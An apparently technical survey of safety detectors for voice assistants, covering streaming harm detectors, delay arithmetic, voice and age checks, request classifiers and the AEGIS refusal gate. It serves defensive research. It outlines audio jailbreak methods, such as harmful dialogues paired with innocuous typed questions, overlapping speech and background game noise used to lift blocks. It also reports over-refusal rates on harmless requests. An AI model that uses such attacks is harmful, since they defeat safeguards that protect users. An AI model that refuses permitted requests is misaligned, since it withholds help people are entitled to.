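Kavumba and colleagues trained a detector, StreamGuard, to predict the average harmfulness of the ways a partial answer might continue. To estimate this average for training, they had four language models write four continuations each, and a safety classifier scored all 16. If 12 of the 16 continuations of "To start a car without its key, first" scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the training target would be 0.75. Because StreamGuard predicts the average directly, it doesn't have to generate continuations during a conversation.

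The detector was tested on 813 harmful answers, and an answer counted as unsafe after two unsafe predictions in a row. The largest version stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and it missed 4.9%. The comparable Qwen3Guard model stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. On a separate test, both models flagged about 4.5% of harmless answers.

Kavumba and colleagues count a stop as on time if it comes by the end of the first harmful sentence, because the test set marks where harm begins only to the nearest sentence. A listener could therefore hear nearly all of that sentence even when the stop counts as on time.

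### Checking one sentence at a time

Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict. Their detector, SentGuard, waits for a complete sentence and holds it in a buffer. While SentGuard checks the first sentence, the language model writes the second. If the first is safe, the system releases it, and SentGuard then checks the first two together. If SentGuard classifies the text as unsafe, the user never receives the sentence that triggered that verdict.

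To train SentGuard, the researchers built a dataset of 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples around the sentence where harm first appears. They then compared detectors on five test sets, and the figures below are averages across them.

| Detector | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Harmless answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 69.6% | 9.3% |
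| GPT-5.5, without special training | 66.3% | 17.8% |

SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because it was trained on similar data, but it also caught the largest share of harmful answers within two sentences on the other four test sets. It wrongly flagged from 4.5% of harmless answers on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

A wrongful interruption rate of 7.4% would be intolerable in ordinary conversation. If errors were independent, a harmless conversation with 20 answers would have a 79% chance of at least one. These test sets contain many borderline answers, so the rate should be much lower for everyday questions, such as those about the weather, but an operator would have to measure it.

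SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check. In a simulation with 160-token answers split into 16 pieces, pausing the language model for every check added 576 milliseconds. Running each check while the model wrote the next piece added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because each piece took longer to write than to check. Even at 320 tokens a second, the added delay was 102.5 milliseconds.

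Those figures exclude the time to generate the first piece. At 20 tokens a second, a ten-token piece takes half a second, so the user would wait about 0.54 seconds to see anything. In a cascade whose speech synthesizer already waits for a full sentence, the added delay would be only the 36 milliseconds.

All three teams tested their detectors only on written text. Yu and colleagues expect audio to be harder because harm can unfold continuously in the sound, without clear sentence boundaries. Researchers would need new ways to divide the audio and label the pieces. If a speech model writes its answer as text first, SentGuard's method should carry over fairly directly because the text still has punctuation. The method wouldn't help with a mocking tone that builds over several sentences, or a scream that begins in the middle of one.

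### How much the listener hears

A short calculation gives the amount of harmful speech that plays before a stop. Let c be the length of the speech chunk that the detector judges, d the time the detector takes, and b the playback buffer, which is how far playback lags behind generation, all in seconds. Suppose the model generates speech at the speed at which it plays.

If the model starts generating a chunk at time 0, it finishes at time c, and the verdict arrives at c + d. Playback of the chunk starts at time b. By the time of the verdict, the listener has therefore heard c + d − b seconds, or nothing if that number is negative:

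audio heard before a stop = max(0, c + d − b).

This is the worst case, in which the harmful speech starts with the first word of the chunk. If it starts x seconds into the chunk, the listener hears x seconds less of it.

At 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence lasts four seconds, which is the chunk length used in the table. The table compares two detectors. One takes 0.036 seconds, like SentGuard, and the other takes 1.42 seconds, the time Kang and colleagues measured for AudioGuard. Without a buffer, the assistant would start speaking after 0.24 seconds, as the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni model does.

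| Buffer | Time to first sound | Heard before a stop, fast detector | Heard before a stop, slow detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.24 s | 4.04 s (10 words) | 5.42 s (14 words) |
| 1 s | 1.24 s | 3.04 s (8 words) | 4.42 s (11 words) |
| 2 s | 2.24 s | 2.04 s (5 words) | 3.42 s (9 words) |
| 4 s | 4.24 s | 0.04 s (0 words) | 1.42 s (4 words) |
| 5.5 s | 5.74 s | 0 s | 0 s |

Each second of buffering means the user hears one second less of a harmful response before the system stops it, but it also delays every response by a second. A four-second pause before every answer would make an assistant unpleasant to talk to.

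Using smaller chunks is the easier remedy. With one-second chunks, a half-second buffer and the fast detector, the listener hears 0.54 seconds, little more than a word, before playback stops. But each one-second chunk adds only two or three words, so the detector has to judge fragments again. The Streaming Content Monitor scores every token but waits for four harmful ones before acting, so its effective chunk length is the time the model takes to speak those four tokens.

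The buffer can be much shorter when the model generates speech faster than it plays, because c in the formula is then the time needed to generate the chunk. At the larger Qwen3.5-Omni model's speed, four seconds of speech take 0.76 seconds to generate, so a buffer of 0.8 seconds is enough with the fast detector and 2.2 seconds with the slow one. Only the first chunk needs this buffer. Even with the slow detector, the verdict on the second chunk arrives after about 2.9 seconds, before the first four-second chunk finishes playing.

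A stock phrase could hide the remaining wait. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), developers can have GPT-Realtime-2, a turn-based voice model, say a phrase such as "let me check that" before its main response. OpenAI offers this to show users that the model is working, but it could also give a detector time to run. Those four words take 1.6 seconds to say, twice as long as the fast detector needs. A full-duplex model gains less from this because it can't generate far ahead.

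The formula also assumes that sound stops as soon as the detector flags a response. Stopping the model isn't enough if several seconds of speech are already buffered on the user's device. When a response is interrupted over a WebRTC connection, OpenAI's developer tools clear that audio automatically. For WebSocket connections, OpenAI tells developers to stop playback themselves. If they don't, the app will play the rest of the buffered answer after the detector has flagged it.

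### Safeguards in deployed voice systems

OpenAI's GPT-Live models have the most fully described safeguards of this kind. Runtime checks can steer or interrupt a response, play a spoken safety message or end the call. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI has added automated monitors that can interrupt and end a call, and it may degrade the service for users who repeatedly abuse it. GPT-Live can also hand difficult work to other OpenAI models, whose own safeguards then apply to that work. OpenAI says it designed the combined safeguards to be on par with those for its text models.

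OpenAI has published almost nothing about how well its runtime checks work. The GPT-Live system card doesn't give the detectors' recall, false positive rate or delay, or the chunk length and buffer size. Without the delay, chunk length and buffer size, outsiders can't calculate how much of a response a listener would hear before it was stopped. The card also doesn't explain what steering involves, or whether a check finishes before the user hears the words it covers. Its evaluations measure the models' responses, and OpenAI's red teamers (people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave) worked with the system-level protections switched off. That is a good way to test the models' training, but it provides no evidence about the detectors.

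OpenAI runs classifiers over live sessions on its Realtime interface and can halt a conversation that violates its rules on harmful content. *Class RealtimeResponseStatus.Reason*, a reference page for Java programmers, lists a separate status for a response that a server-side safety filter has cut off. A developer's program can therefore distinguish a safety stop from an interruption by the user, and perhaps play an explanation instead of leaving the user in silence.

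Developers can add their own checks, which OpenAI's tools run by default on every 100 characters of the response's transcript and again on the final version. A hundred characters of English is about 17 words, or nearly seven seconds of speech. OpenAI says the check can often cut off unsafe output before the user hears it, because speaking usually takes longer than generating the transcript. That seems right, though the user could still hear the first few words. If the model generated speech at five times playback speed and playback began without a buffer, the user would have heard three words by the time the first check started, after about 1.3 seconds. Developers can also check only the final transcript, which saves computation but means the user may hear unsafe output before it is checked.

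A cascade can wait to synthesize speech until the answer passes the detector, as OpenAI suggests for support calls. The user then never hears any part of a rejected answer, but hears nothing until the language model and the detector have finished.

Google describes similar controls in less detail. Google Cloud's documentation lists a status for generation that stopped because of a possible safety violation, and states that streamed content is empty when a filter blocks it. This applies to Google's models in general, not specifically to live speech. For Gemini's Live interface, *Gemini.Types.Live.Enums.TurnCompleteReason*, a documentation page for the third-party library GeminiEx, lists "response rejected by the service" among the reasons a turn can end. The page doesn't give the grounds for rejection, so this may or may not be a safety filter.

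A useful test of any of these systems would play complete conversations through the deployed product and record how many harmful words the listener hears, how often the system interrupts harmless answers and how much delay the checks add. Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) found in *Duplex Jail* that the safety of some full-duplex models depends on when the user's speech arrives. Turn-by-turn tests are therefore insufficient, and the test would also have to vary that timing.

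## Detecting harm in the voice and in sounds

Text detectors can't catch harm that lies in the voice or in other sounds. Suppose the driver gets home and asks the assistant to read a bedtime story to their young daughter. The transcript is the same whether the assistant uses its usual voice, a copy of the driver's voice or the voice of a small child. To tell these voices apart, a detector has to analyze the audio. Often it also has to consider the words along with the sound, because a childlike voice that is fine in a bedtime story is unacceptable in a sexual one.

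### Checking for an approved voice

The operator of a voice assistant knows which voice the assistant should have, so the operator can check for that voice without identifying any voice that replaces it. A typical check uses a speaker encoder, a network that turns clips of speech into vectors so that vectors for the same person are close together. The system stores a vector for the approved voice, computes one for each stretch of output, and blocks the output if the two are too far apart.

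In 2024, OpenAI used a classifier to check GPT-4o's voice, though it didn't publish the classifier's design. While GPT-4o was generating audio, the classifier compared the output with the preset voice chosen for the conversation and blocked it if they didn't match. In internal tests, it did almost as well in other languages (precision 0.95, recall 1.0) as in English (0.96 and 1.0). The test clips included other preset voices, various human recordings, and cases where GPT-4o had used a voice from the prompt. A recall of 1.0 means the classifier caught every deviation in the tests that OpenAI considered "meaningful", a term it didn't define.

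OpenAI didn't publish the mix of test clips, so readers can't tell from the precision figures how often the classifier cut off a normal conversation. A precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier cut off one normal conversation in 24 if half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, but only about one in 2,400 if 1% did. OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary.

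Natural changes in a voice are a likely source of false alarms. *Speech After Gender* (2024) tested an encoder from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, on people whose vocal texture varies between recordings. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts the wrong speaker as often as it rejects the right one, was 0.8% on a standard test and 29% on these people. An assistant that whispers or plays a character could be mistaken for a different speaker for the same reason. Singing might cause the same problem, but for copyright reasons OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to sing in its first limited release and built filters to block music.

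Voice checks now have to distinguish more voices, because OpenAI has widened the choice of preset voices for GPT-Live-1 and offers custom voices on request. OpenAI reports that red teamers tested the GPT-Live models with impersonation and childlike voices, and that the models complied with its policy on voice cloning from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) also describes a SynthID watermark that lets a verification tool recognize supported audio as OpenAI's. The watermark helps people trace a recording later, but it doesn't stop anyone from hearing a harmful response.

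### Combining the voice with the words

A text-to-speech service that offers thousands of voices can't check its output against a single approved voice. It needs to identify which voices are risky and which words make them risky. Kang and colleagues built AudioGuard for cases like this. It runs two detectors on the same audio in parallel and uses rules to combine their scores.

One detector, SoundGuard, works on the waveform. A SpeechBrain speaker encoder turns the audio into a vector, and a small network uses the vector to score each label separately from 0 to 1. A clip can therefore score high for both a politician's voice and gunfire. The labels cover more than 6,000 public figures, childlike voices, and six groups of harmful sounds, such as gunfire, cries of distress and forced entry. Kang and colleagues normally train only the small network, not the encoder.

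The other detector, ContentGuard, transcribes the speech with Whisper and passes the transcript to TextGuard, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 language model. TextGuard scores the transcript for 15 categories of harm. To prepare it for recognition errors, Kang and colleagues trained it partly on text converted to speech with a synthesizer and back to text with a recognizer. This raised its accuracy on their speech test from 0.902 to 0.936.

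A rule names one or more sound labels, one or more content categories, or some of each. Let sₖ be SoundGuard's score for label k, let cⱼ be TextGuard's score for category j, and let τ stand for the threshold in each case. The rule triggers only if

sₖ ≥ τₖ for every label k in the rule, and cⱼ ≥ τⱼ for every category j in the rule.

The operator lists the rules in order of priority and gives each an action, such as blocking the audio or sending it for review. The operator can change a policy by editing a rule, without retraining a detector.

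Take a rule that blocks misinformation in a public figure's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. The scores here are invented.

| Response | Public-figure voice | Misinformation | Does the rule trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong election date in a politician's voice | 0.88 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Wrong election date in the assistant's usual voice | 0.03 | 0.74 | No |
| Weather forecast in the politician's voice | 0.88 | 0.02 | No |
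| Wrong election date in a rough copy of the politician's voice | 0.46 | 0.97 | No |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. TextGuard detects the misinformation with near certainty, but that can't make up for a voice score just below the threshold, even though the voice might still fool many listeners.

Requiring both scores to pass also lowers recall, but it raises far fewer false alarms. If the detectors' errors are independent and each catches 90% of what it looks for, the rule catches only 81% of harmful combinations. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, the rule wrongly flags only 0.25% of them. Accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. In Kang and colleagues' tests, average accuracy was 0.866 with all thresholds at 0.5, but 0.358 at 0.1 and 0.404 at 0.9.

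AudioGuard's list of public figures doesn't include the driver, so a copy of the driver's voice would trigger nothing. A check that the output uses the approved voice would catch it. SoundGuard recognizes whose voice it is but doesn't detect whether the voice is a copy, so a genuine recording of the politician giving the wrong date would trigger the same rule. This matters for a platform that accepts uploads.

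### How far to trust AudioGuard's results

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard partly on their own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench. They took rules from the safety policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord, and produced audio that broke them, using cloned celebrity voices, childlike voices and sound effects. The benchmark has 13,535 English clips. The spoken clips include 4,275 unsafe ones and the same number of harmless ones with misleading cues, like a siren in a film. They also translated 1,350 examples into each of 16 other languages. The benchmark includes only clips on which all three human checkers agreed.

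A prediction counts as correct only if both the sound label and the content label are right, but clips without speech need only the right sound label. The ElevenLabs test in the table uses speech from the commercial voice generator of the same name.

| | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| AudioSafetyBench, non-speech sounds | 0.876 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
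| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Average of four outside benchmarks | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| Average of all seven tests | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.672 |
| Seconds per clip | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.54 |

AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 by about 25 points on its makers' own tests but by only four on the outside benchmarks. The same team chose the categories, trained AudioGuard on them and wrote the test, so some of the larger lead probably comes from training and testing on the same categories. The team also kept an unsafe clip only if ordinary transcript moderation had failed to flag it. This makes the test harder, but it also makes transcripts look less useful than they are in everyday traffic.

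On the speech test, the two systems judged the words about equally well (0.936 for TextGuard and 0.934 for Gemini 3), so the whole gap came from the voices. The general models had to name the celebrity in a fixed format, and a program compared their answers with the correct labels by exact string matching. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, and if GPT-Audio follows the same policy, its low score may partly reflect refusals. The prompt also asked only about the speaker and the safety of the content, not about other sounds, which did not help the models on the non-speech test.

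The delays aren't comparable either. Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor but queried Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so the delays for those two models include network time. Two smaller models, Gemma 3n and Audio Flamingo 3, were faster than AudioGuard, at 0.82 and 1.04 seconds, but much less accurate.

Some of AudioGuard's accuracy figures contradict each other. If a prediction must be right about both the sound and the content, the joint score can't be higher than the score for sound alone. But on the ElevenLabs test, the joint score is 0.890 and the sound score is 0.790. The non-speech test appears to have the same problem in the main text, where the joint score is 0.876 and the sound score is 0.815. The appendix gives the sound score as 0.875, which nearly removes the conflict.

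The ElevenLabs gap may be a typo, since every other system on that test has identical joint and sound scores. But the matching scores are odd too, because all six systems also have them on the speech test, which would mean that no system ever got the voice right and the words wrong. That is hard to believe, since Audio Flamingo 3 misjudged the words in nearly half of those clips. Gemini 3's joint score on non-speech sounds (0.749) is also well above its sound score (0.573), although the two should be equal.

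AudioGuard still outscores Gemini 3 after a rough correction. If every joint score is cut to the lowest of its published components, AudioGuard's average falls to about 0.85 and Gemini 3's to about 0.69. It is therefore credible that a dedicated detector recognizes risky voices better than a general model, but the exact margin isn't reliable. Kang and colleagues also don't give a false positive rate, so an operator can't tell from these results how many harmless responses AudioGuard would block. Background noise lowered AudioGuard's score on the speech test only modestly, from 0.832 to 0.793.

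### When the speaker or the setting makes an answer unsafe

Instructions for replacing a ceiling light are harmless for most adults but risky for a six-year-old. Neither the answer's words nor its voice reveals the problem. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how speech models handle such cases. It uses requests that are acceptable from an ordinary adult, recorded or synthesized so that the audio changes the right response. In one, a speaker with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away.

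A response counted as safe only if it mentioned the relevant cue and then gave a warning or refused. Separately, Wang and colleagues asked each model a direct question about the same audio, such as whether the speaker was a child or an adult. They also gave text models a written description of the cue and used the safest result as a reference. Each pair of figures in the table shows how often the model recognized the cue, followed by how often it responded safely.

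| Cue | Qwen3-Omni | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini-3-Pro | Text model told of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 90.0% / 0.5% | 57.5% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 39.5% | 92.5% |
| Slurred speech | 61.2% / 12.6% | 92.8% / 2.7% | 92.5% / 76.1% | 100.0% |
| Child in the background | 91.5% / 0.5% | 39.1% / 0.0% | 84.5% / 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Angry speaker | 44.0% / 0.0% | 26.7% / 0.0% | 64.3% / 16.3% | 88.8% |

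Qwen3-Omni usually recognized a child when asked, but almost never changed its answer because of it, even though Wang and colleagues had told every model to consider the speaker and the background as well as the words. As in Mangla's tests, a written description of the cue might therefore help more than better recognition of it. If a detector recognized 83% of children and a text model acted on 92.5% of its reports, the system would respond safely about 77% of the time, roughly twice as often as Gemini-3-Pro did alone.

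That estimate is optimistic, because the recognition figures may be too high. Every clip in these sets contains the cue, so a model inclined to answer "child" would score well without being able to tell children from adults. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a small dataset that is better for testing this because it has each of 70 requests in both a child's voice and an adult's. The scoring rule biases the figures downward, since a cautious answer that doesn't mention the child earns no credit. Most of the speech was synthetic, with deliberately obvious cues, and models may do worse with subtler ones.

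The setting can matter for privacy too. When other people could be heard nearby during a sensitive conversation, Gemini-3-Pro warned the user or held back in 94.3% of cases, while GPT-4o-Audio did so in 8.3%. Gemini-3-Pro's result shows that a speech model can respond to such cues.

Harm conveyed by tone is harder to detect. *Towards Probing Speech-Specific Risks in Large Multimodal Models* (2024) lists malicious sarcasm and threats among the risks that depend on delivery, and Wang and colleagues note that the models in that study detected such risks only slightly better than chance. AudioGuard has no label for tone, so it would let a contemptuous "well done" through unless the words triggered a rule.

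### When sounds make alarming speech harmless

Background sound can also show that alarming speech is harmless. For example, someone shouting about killing everyone in the building is alarming in a quiet room but ordinary over the noise of a video game. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines 500 harmful-sounding sentences with background audio that explains them, from settings such as sports, cooking and emergency response. In a sample that people checked, 92% of the sentences seemed harmful alone, and 95% seemed harmless with the background audio.

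Of the 12 models tested, Qwen2-Audio refused the fewest harmless combinations (17.8%) and a small Gemini 2.5 model refused the most (66.2%). The published scores imply that both refused about 83% of the sentences without the background, so general caution doesn't explain the difference. Adding the background lowered Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate much more than the Gemini model's. Qwen2-Audio may have understood the scenes better, or the extra noise may have disrupted its refusals.

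These figures concern refusals by speech models, but a detector that reads only a transcript has the same problem. An operator could use sound labels to lift a block as well as impose one, for example by sending violent words spoken over video game sounds to review instead of blocking them. Attackers could easily exploit this on input by playing a recording of a video game in the background. The approach is safer for output, where the system generates the sounds itself.

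### Errors in guessing a speaker's age

A system can reliably apply rules about children only if it can tell which speakers are children. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose speech models on recordings of American children aged 5 to 11, asking whether each speaker was over 13. The models wrongly answered "yes" 2.5% to 42.5% of the time, depending on the model and the recordings.

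GPT-4o's preview audio model wrongly judged 2.5% of the children to be over 13 from 30 seconds of speech, and 42.5% from six seconds. From exact transcripts of the 30-second clips, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the GPT-4o model each judged more than half of the children to be over 13, compared with 11.6% and 2.5% from the audio. A cascade that passes on only the words therefore loses most of the evidence about age.

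An age check that users can retry would let many children through, even if its error rate on each attempt is modest. With background noise added, Gemini gave the wrong answer only 6.1% of the time, but over 27 answers per child, it judged 68% of the children to be over 13 at least once.

The 42.5% error rate leaves out cases where the GPT-4o model refused to answer. The rate falls to 14.7% if the product treats those speakers as children and rises to 80.1% if it treats them as adults. The model's successor refused every question about whether a child was over 13 or over 18 in one set of recordings, so the product's default for refusals would have decided every case.

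Stewart and colleagues also found a fault that accuracy measures would not have explained. A software library had encoded the recordings twice, so Gemini received unreadable data instead of speech. It still returned confident age estimates, averaging 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. The logs showed no error. Operators can guard against this by regularly running recordings with known answers through the complete system.

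When the researchers treated a speaker as over 13 only if the model answered "yes" and also estimated an age of at least 13, the error rate fell below 3% in ten of twelve conditions. But their recordings include no teenagers or adults, so they couldn't measure how many adults this rule would treat as children. Classifiers built for age may also do better than these general models.

The assistant's synthetic voice has no real age, so a detector checking its output can only judge whether listeners would take the voice for a child's. Human ratings of the generated voices would be a better standard for this than recordings of actual children.

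### Privacy

A system that checks every caller's age or identity collects sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong. Developers usually train speech models to withhold such information. OpenAI raised GPT-4o's rate of correct refusals to identify a speaker by voice from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. It also trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess traits such as a speaker's intelligence and to hedge about accents, which raised correct behavior on such questions from 60% to 84%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most other models rarely refused to infer personal traits from a voice, and their guesses were right often enough to be a privacy risk.

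A detector needs some of the same information, but it doesn't need to keep that information or share it with the speech model. If a rule depends only on whether the caller sounds like a child, the detector can pass on that one score and delete the vector that represents the caller's voice. Identifying speakers is more difficult, because a system that recognizes 6,000 public figures has to compare each voice with what it has learned about them. The approved-voice check is the least intrusive, since it examines only the assistant's speech.

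## Predicting an unsafe response from the request and the model's internal states

A check on the request, or on the hidden states the model computes while processing it, can finish before the assistant starts speaking. If the check works, the listener hears no harmful speech. However, the check has to predict whether the response will be harmful before the model has generated it.

### Detectors that take in the request

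*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that works directly on the request's audio. The encoder from a small version of Whisper turns the audio into a sequence of vectors. VoiceSHIELD averages these into one vector, and a two-layer network converts that into a probability that the request is malicious. The team trained only this network, which has about 130,000 weights. Whisper can transcribe the speech from the same vectors in parallel, so the detector doesn't have to wait for a transcript. It takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor, about half the time the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni model needs to output its first sound.

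In a test of 947 clips, VoiceSHIELD caught 293 of 300 malicious requests and flagged one of 647 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.9865. Four of the seven it missed had loud background noise, and two were shorter than two seconds.

The test was narrow, though. "Malicious" here means an attack on the voice system itself, such as a demand for its hidden instructions or a customer's card number, so a plain question about stealing a car probably wouldn't count. The harmless clips are requests like "Set a timer for 10 minutes", which are hard to mistake for an attack. Voice actors recorded all the clips in English in a studio. When Feng and colleagues tried VoiceSHIELD on other requests, the share of harmless ones refused rose from 17% to 31%.

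Averaging also dilutes short commands, so a two-second command in a 30-second recording makes up only a fifteenth of the average. VoiceSHIELD also cuts off anything beyond 30 seconds. An operator would have to split long requests and score each part.

Some requests are harmful only when their parts are combined. Suppose two people in a recording discuss how to steal cars, and the user types, "How would I do what they describe?" The typed question looks harmless, and nobody in the recording asks the assistant for anything. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SACRED-Bench, a benchmark built partly from dialogues like this. The benchmark also includes harmful speech overlapping with harmless speech, and harmful sounds underneath harmless speech.

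The paper's detector, SALMONN-Guard, takes in speech, other sounds and typed text together. It is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech model with seven billion parameters, and can label a request or generate a refusal. Attacks succeeded against it 11.3% of the time, compared with 66.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The abstract gives SALMONN-Guard's rate as about 20%, but 11.3% matches the rates for the three attack types after correcting two clip counts that the paper seems to have swapped.

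For the overlapping speech and the harmful sounds, an attack counted as successful if the model failed to recognize the harm, for instance by calling a recording suitable for a five-year-old, so those figures measure recognition rather than harmful answers. SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless clips, but these were controls for the overlap and sound tests. The dialogue test included no harmless dialogues, so a detector that flagged every conversation between two people would have done very well on it. Two kinds of attack absent from SALMONN-Guard's training data provide better evidence. They succeeded 0% and 3% of the time against SALMONN-Guard, compared with 13% and 23% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

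SALMONN-Guard's main drawback is that the operator has to run a second large model on every request. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, avoid this by classifying vectors that the main model computes anyway. (The similarly named *OmniGuard* (2025) is a separate guard model that generates written reasoning about text, images, video and audio.)

Their method starts by looking for a layer where a spoken sentence and its transcript produce similar vectors. They score each layer by

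U = (average similarity of matching pairs) − (average similarity of mismatched pairs),

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If recordings have a similarity of 0.8 to their own transcripts and 0.3 to other transcripts, U is 0.5. The subtraction matters because a layer that gave every sentence nearly the same vector would have a high similarity for matching pairs but would be useless. In LLaMA-Omni, a speech model with 32 layers, U peaked at layer 21. Verma and colleagues averaged that layer's vectors over each request and trained a small network to classify the result.

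The classifier's accuracy averaged 93.1% over nine sets of spoken requests. Most of these sets contain only harmful requests, so the average is closer to recall than to overall accuracy. Accuracy was lowest, at 82.0%, on a set that also has harmless examples. The classifier took 0.04 seconds to process a whole dataset of written requests, excluding the main model's own computation, while the fastest separate guard model took 4.85 seconds.

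### Where the risk is readable

OMNIGUARD's classifier is a probe. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is a hidden state, w and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

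In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used probes to study why audio jailbreaks succeed. The model might fail to detect that a request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. To tell these apart, they collected harmful requests that a model had answered unsafely and harmless requests that it had answered safely. For each layer, they trained a separate linear probe on the hidden states at the last token of each request.

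Liao and colleagues then estimated each layer's tendency toward refusal. A language model normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. They did this for every layer, added up the probabilities of tokens that typically begin a refusal, and averaged the sum over the whole response.

In Qwen2-Audio, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests increasingly well in the middle and late layers, but the refusal probability stayed near zero through the last layer. The other five models showed a similar pattern, which Liao and colleagues call the risk-to-refusal gap.

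The model's low refusal probability is unsurprising, because the study selected harmful requests that the model answered. Averaging over the response lowers the probability further, because words such as "sorry" usually come only at the start. The useful result is that evidence of risk was still detectable where the model's safety training had failed.

### Turning a risk score into a refusal

AEGIS uses this evidence to make the model refuse. It leaves the original weights fixed and adds a gate in a middle layer and LoRA adapters in later layers. It processes each request as follows.

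1. The model processes the request up to the gate's layer, which Liao and colleagues choose for each model from the probe results.
2. A small network f converts the hidden state at the last token into a risk score between 0 and 1, g = σ(f(h)).
3. If g is below a threshold, the adapters stay off and the model answers as usual.
4. If g is above the threshold, each adapted layer changes its hidden state from h to h + α g B(A(h)).
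5. The system raises α step by step until the output meets a preset test for refusal.

In the formula, the matrix A compresses the hidden state to a few numbers, and the matrix B expands them back to full size. If the hidden state had 4,096 numbers and A compressed it to 16, each adapter would have about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million for a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The factor g scales the change, so at the same α, a request with a score of 0.9 gets a change 1.5 times as large as a request with a score of 0.6. Raising α may also take time, and Liao and colleagues don't report the delay.

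They train the gate and the adapters together by minimizing

L = L_LM + BCE(g, z) + 0.01g,

where z is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The first term trains the model to produce the target response. The second, binary cross-entropy, penalizes wrong risk scores: −log g for a harmful request and −log(1 − g) for a harmless one. If a harmless request gets a score of 0.9, this penalty is 2.30, but at 0.1 it is only 0.11. The last term discourages high scores in general, but it never exceeds 0.01, so the second term does nearly all the work of training the gate.

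### How well AEGIS works

Liao and colleagues tested six models on three jailbreak benchmarks: AJailBench, parts of JALMBench, and the dialogues from SACRED-Bench. The attacks included altered waveforms and disguised wording, and they covered several languages. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, labeled each response as safe or unsafe.

Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the unsafe rate fell from 17.9% to 0.4% when the training data included other examples from the tested benchmark. When Liao and colleagues left that benchmark out of training, the average was 2.6%, which is the better guide to how AEGIS would handle an unfamiliar attack. The rates in this second test differed greatly among the six models.

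| Model and benchmark | Unsafe, no defense | Unsafe, AEGIS | Unsafe, AEGIS trained without this benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, AJailBench | 12.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, JALMBench | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, SACRED-Bench | 42.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Voxtral Small, AJailBench | 18.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| Voxtral Small, JALMBench | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.2% |
| Voxtral Small, SACRED-Bench | 26.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

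AEGIS transferred almost perfectly in Qwen2-Audio, but in Voxtral Small more than half of the unsafe responses remained on two of the three unfamiliar benchmarks.

Liao and colleagues measured over-refusal with a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can sound alarming. The six models wrongly refused 16.9% of these requests without AEGIS, and AEGIS raised that rate by an average of 6.3 percentage points. This is an increase of more than a third, though Liao and colleagues call it marginal. Voxtral Small's rate rose from 3.2% to 10.9%. The increase should be smaller for everyday requests, because XSTest's are deliberately difficult.

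Researchers measured the gate's value with an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. All three versions tested run on Qwen2-Audio.

| Version | Unsafe, AJailBench | Unsafe, JALMBench | Unsafe, SACRED-Bench | Added over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in every layer | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 22.1 points |
| Adapters in late layers, no gate | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 21.9 points |
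| AEGIS, with gate | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.3 points |

The gate keeps the adapters from interfering with most harmless requests. Qwen2-Audio refused about 37% of XSTest requests without any defense, 42% with AEGIS, and about 59% with ungated adapters. The gate makes little difference to safety, because the adapters can produce refusals without it.

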